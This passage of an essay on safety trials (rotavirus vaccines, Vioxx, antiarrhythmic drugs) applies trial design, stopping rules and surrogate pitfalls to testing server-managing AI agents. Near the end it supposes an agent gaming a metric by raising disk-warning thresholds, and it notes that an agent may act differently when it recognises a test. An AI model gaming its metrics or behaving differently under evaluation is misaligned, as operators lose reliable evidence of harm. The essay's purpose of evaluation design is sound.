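Neither study had enough power to settle the question. CDC still recommended in July that doctors postpone the vaccine, because all three sources pointed to an increased risk. The rotavirus season was also four to six months away in most of the country, so waiting carried little risk. According to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, the agency's advisers concluded in October, from further data, that the vaccine raised the risk in the first one to two weeks after vaccination, and they withdrew their recommendation.

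By then, infants had already been harmed. At three doses each, 1.5 million doses is enough for 500,000 infants, and one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants would mean 50 to 100 extra cases.

The size of the effect remained in dispute. Miller, Nakagomi and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception and an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine*, objected that the data showed only a clustering of cases in time. If the vaccine brought forward cases that would have happened anyway, an excess in the first weeks would be followed by a deficit, and a comparison over a full year would show no difference. An evaluation over a long period can therefore miss an early harm that a shorter one would detect.

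### Sizing the trials of RotaTeq and Rotarix

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when RotaShield left the market. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the four-year trial that followed, at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. At the usual rate, the planners expected only about eight cases of intussusception among 60,000 infants in the weeks after their doses, and they set two rules in advance.

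1. An independent board learned which arm each confirmed case belonged to as soon as it came in. It could recommend stopping if the 95% interval for the relative risk lay entirely above 1. It applied this rule to the 42 days after each dose and separately to the first seven.
2. To pass, the vaccine needed a 95% interval whose upper end was no higher than 10. If 60,000 infants weren't enough, Merck would enrol 10,000 more at a time, up to 100,000.

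With eight cases in total, a tenfold limit allows at most four in the vaccine group. The stopping rule was also strict, and six vaccine cases with none on placebo over 42 days would trigger it. The board also compared vaccine cases from the first seven days with placebo cases from all 42, and three vaccine cases were then enough, even with one on placebo.

The planners made no correction for repeated looks at the data, because they preferred stopping too early to stopping too late. In their simulations, the trial had a 6% chance of being stopped for safety if the vaccine was harmless, and an 85% or 91% chance if it had RotaShield's pattern of risk, depending on which CDC study the pattern came from.

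A trial with about 35,000 infants per arm could achieve this because most of RotaShield's harm came soon after a dose. Watching for only one week after each of the three doses picks up about a fifth as many coincidental cases as watching for 102 days. If all the extra cases fall in those weeks, a single check at the end of the trial has about 46% power to detect an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 and 90% power to detect one of 1 in 4,670. Repeated checks increase the power. But the planners knew which week to watch only because RotaShield had already harmed infants.

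The trial had not met its target with 60,000 infants, so Merck enrolled another 10,000. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports the result, and the table lists it alongside those for the other two vaccines.

| Trials | Infants, vaccine and control | Cases of intussusception, vaccine and control |
|---|---|---|
| RotaShield, before licensing | 10,054 and 4,633 | 5 and 1 |
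| RotaTeq, within 42 days of a dose | 34,035 and 34,003 | 6 and 5 |
| Rotarix, within 31 days of a dose | 31,673 and 31,552 | 6 and 7 |

For RotaTeq, the adjusted relative risk was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. The 42-day count alone could not rule out two extra cases per 10,000 infants, an excess risk as high as RotaShield's. With so few cases, the result also depended on finding every one. Staff contacted families on days 7, 14 and 42 after each dose, and fewer than 0.1% of infants were lost to follow-up. If 1% had been lost, about 700 infants would have had unknown outcomes, compared with 11 known cases.

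GlaxoSmithKline had to change the criterion for its Rotarix trial midway. Kou (2008), in *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, an assessment for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that the company had planned for 3 cases per 100,000 infants on placebo during the observation period. It meant to use a 90% interval to rule out an extra risk above 2 per 10,000. By May 2004 the two arms together already had 14 cases, roughly ten times the expected rate. With that many cases, chance variation made the interval so wide that even a harmless vaccine would probably fail the original criterion.

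The company raised the limit to 6 extra cases per 10,000 infants, with a 95% interval, before it knew which cases came from which arm. Kou accepted the change because an independent monitoring committee had approved the process, though the new limit would permit 600 extra cases per million infants. Ruiz Palacios, Pérez Schael and colleagues (2006), in *Safety and efficacy of an attenuated vaccine against severe rotavirus gastroenteritis*, reported a difference of −0.32 per 10,000, with an interval from −2.91 to 2.18, well inside the new limit.

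Whether Rotarix would have met the old limit depended on one infant, whose symptoms began on day 29 but who was diagnosed on day 31, a day too late to count. Counting by diagnosis gives six cases against seven, and the upper end of a 90% interval is about 1.7 per 10,000, which is within the limit. Kou counted by first symptoms and got seven against seven, which raises the upper end to about 2.1 per 10,000, above the limit. Kou also preferred the relative risk to the difference in risk, because a small difference can make a rare harm look negligible even when millions of healthy infants will receive the vaccine.

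Trials this large also turn up differences that nobody planned to test. Pharmaceutical Processing World reports that pneumonia-related deaths and convulsions were more common with Rotarix. The manufacturer's other studies showed no such pattern, and the FDA judged the link unproven but asked for further study after approval.

### What the successors' trials missed

Both vaccines turned out to carry a small risk of intussusception. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* cites studies from the United States, Australia, England, Mexico and Brazil that found about 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants, whereas studies in sub-Saharan Africa found none. At Merck's assumed background rate, a trial would need about 580,000 infants per arm to detect 6 extra cases per 100,000 with 80% power, and about 2.1 million per arm to detect 3.

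Even pooling the trials didn't reveal a risk. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combined 25 of them, with 200,594 participants, and found 11 cases with a vaccine and 9 with placebo in the month after vaccination. One of the studies that did suggest a risk used records of 1.2 million RotaTeq doses, according to Live Science's *Rotavirus Vaccine Linked to Serious Intestinal Disorder in Infants*. Experts still considered the benefits greater than the risk. The trials had shown only that a risk as large as RotaShield's was unlikely.

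### Rofecoxib and the first 18 months

Heart attacks and strokes are common enough for a much smaller trial to detect an increase, but they can take years to accumulate. A trial of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck designed to be gentler on the stomach and sold as Vioxx, found more heart attacks than with naproxen, an older painkiller. According to *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), the accepted explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. When the only baseline is another active drug, the comparison can't show whether one drug raises the risk or the other lowers it.

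The placebo-controlled APPROVe trial was designed primarily to test whether three years of rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps. Its cardiovascular results appeared in Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*.

| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patient-years of follow-up | 3,059 | 3,327 |
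| Patients with a confirmed clotting event, such as a heart attack or stroke | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Stopped treatment early | 32% | 25% |

The relative risk was 1.92, with a 95% interval from 1.19 to 3.11. An outside board reviewed the data periodically but had no formal stopping rule. The trial ended on the board's advice on 30 September 2004, only about two months before the planned date, and Merck withdrew the drug.

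Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months and that the increase in risk became apparent after that. They found this pattern only after looking at the results. It mattered a great deal to people who had taken the drug for less than 18 months. According to HealthDay, Merck long maintained that the danger began only after that point.

In 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected the paper. According to NEJM Clinician (2006), the paper had misdescribed its test of whether the risk changed over time, and the journal's statistical consultant said the data did not show that shorter courses were safe. In a letter quoted by HealthDay, the cardiologist Steven Nissen argued that newly released data showed the curves separating within four to six months.

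APPROVe was too small to show when the risk began. If the relative risk was constant at 1.92 and half of the 72 events fell in the first 18 months, a one-sided 5% test on those 36 events would miss the harm about a third of the time. Comparing the relative risk in the two halves is even less reliable, because chance alone could make the ratio between them wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction.

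Bresalier and colleagues also stopped counting events 14 days after a patient's last dose. More patients left the rofecoxib group than the placebo group, including 25 who left because of high blood pressure, compared with 7 on placebo. High blood pressure raises the risk of heart attacks and strokes, so the patients who were no longer counted may have been those at greatest risk. In a commentary for the journal, the statistician Stephen Lagakos warned that such departures could have biased both the curves and the estimated risk.

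Merck's researchers and their colleagues later tried to follow every patient for at least a year after treatment ended. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) reports that, including this extra time, there were 59 heart attacks, strokes and related deaths in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. The relative risk was 1.79 and changed little over the years. According to the paper, the data are compatible with a risk that starts early and lasts for a year after the last dose. Co-author John Baron cautioned in MDedge that the numbers were too small for detailed conclusions about when the risk begins and ends.

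Enrolling more patients in a trial can replace longer follow-up only if the risk is present from the start. An overseer who sees no harm in the first half of a test can't tell whether the risk was present from the start unless that half alone has enough power to detect it.

### Suppressing the symptom

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial did not take long to record deaths, because its patients had recently had heart attacks and died often. It became famous for refuting an early measurement that doctors trusted, the suppression of irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors with many irregular beats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats.

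The trial first gave patients a drug openly and randomised only those whose irregular beats it had suppressed. Treatment had therefore succeeded, as measured by the surrogate, in every patient later assigned to the drug or a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the outcome for two drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

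Irregular heartbeats predicted death, but the drugs also affected the heart in ways that the count of irregular beats didn't capture. A server agent could produce the same pattern by raising the threshold for disk warnings. Warnings predict failures under the baseline, but servers run by the agent would have fewer warnings and more failures.

Testing the surrogate took little effort compared with the harm caused by trusting it. At the death rates observed in the trial, about 300 patients per arm give 80% power to detect the difference. At the server agent's catastrophe rate, an equivalent test needs 84,000 tickets per arm, so an operator is more likely to skip it.

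### Applying the methods to agents

An operator can randomise more easily than a doctor can, because software can assign each ticket at random to the agent or the baseline. Without random assignment, staff might give the agent the easier tickets. Kaiser's researchers had to adjust for a similar imbalance, because their vaccinated and unvaccinated infants differed in age. In the RotaTeq trial, the experts who confirmed each case did not know which arm it came from. An operator can do the same by not telling whoever grades the damage whether the agent or the baseline handled the ticket.

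The stopping rules of medical trials also apply to agent tests, including the decision to accept more false alarms in order to stop a harmful product sooner. Under the RotaTeq trial's 42-day boundary, the test would end if the agent caused six catastrophes and the baseline caused none. The server agent would take about 60,000 tickets to cause six. All 15 infants in the VAERS reports recovered, but six customers may not get their databases back. The operator should therefore run as much of the trial as possible on copies of the databases.

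After release, an operator can collect better data than the surveillance that caught RotaShield. CDC had to estimate the normal rate from earlier years of New York hospital records and couldn't know how many cases went unreported. An operator can log every ticket and keep sending a random tenth to the baseline, which provides a current control group at all times. Both successor vaccines had follow-up studies already planned when they were released. According to CenterWatch, the Rotarix study was to cover about 44,000 infants and have 80% power to detect a relative risk of 2.5.

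Other features of medical trials have no counterpart in software. For example, an infant's bowel reacts to a vaccine in the same way whether or not a trial is under way, whereas an agent may recognise a test and behave differently. Hiding the assignment from the staff doesn't prevent this. Randomising live tickets avoids the problem, but any harm the agent causes is then real.

A vaccine also stays the same for years. Evidence on RotaTeq could build up from 34,000 infants in the trial to more than a million doses in use because the product was the same throughout. If an operator replaces the agent's model every two months and sends 1,000 tickets a day to each arm, each version handles about 60,000 tickets, fewer than the 84,000 the comparison needs.

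Finally, one infant's intussusception doesn't cause another's, and a vaccine reaches the population slowly. In the areas CDC investigated, fewer than 13% of infants under one had received any RotaShield. But an update to an agent can reach every customer on the same day, and a single bad configuration can then damage all their servers before anyone files a report. An operator can slow the rollout by giving each new version to 1% of customers first, but this limits only the harms that appear before the other 99% get the update.
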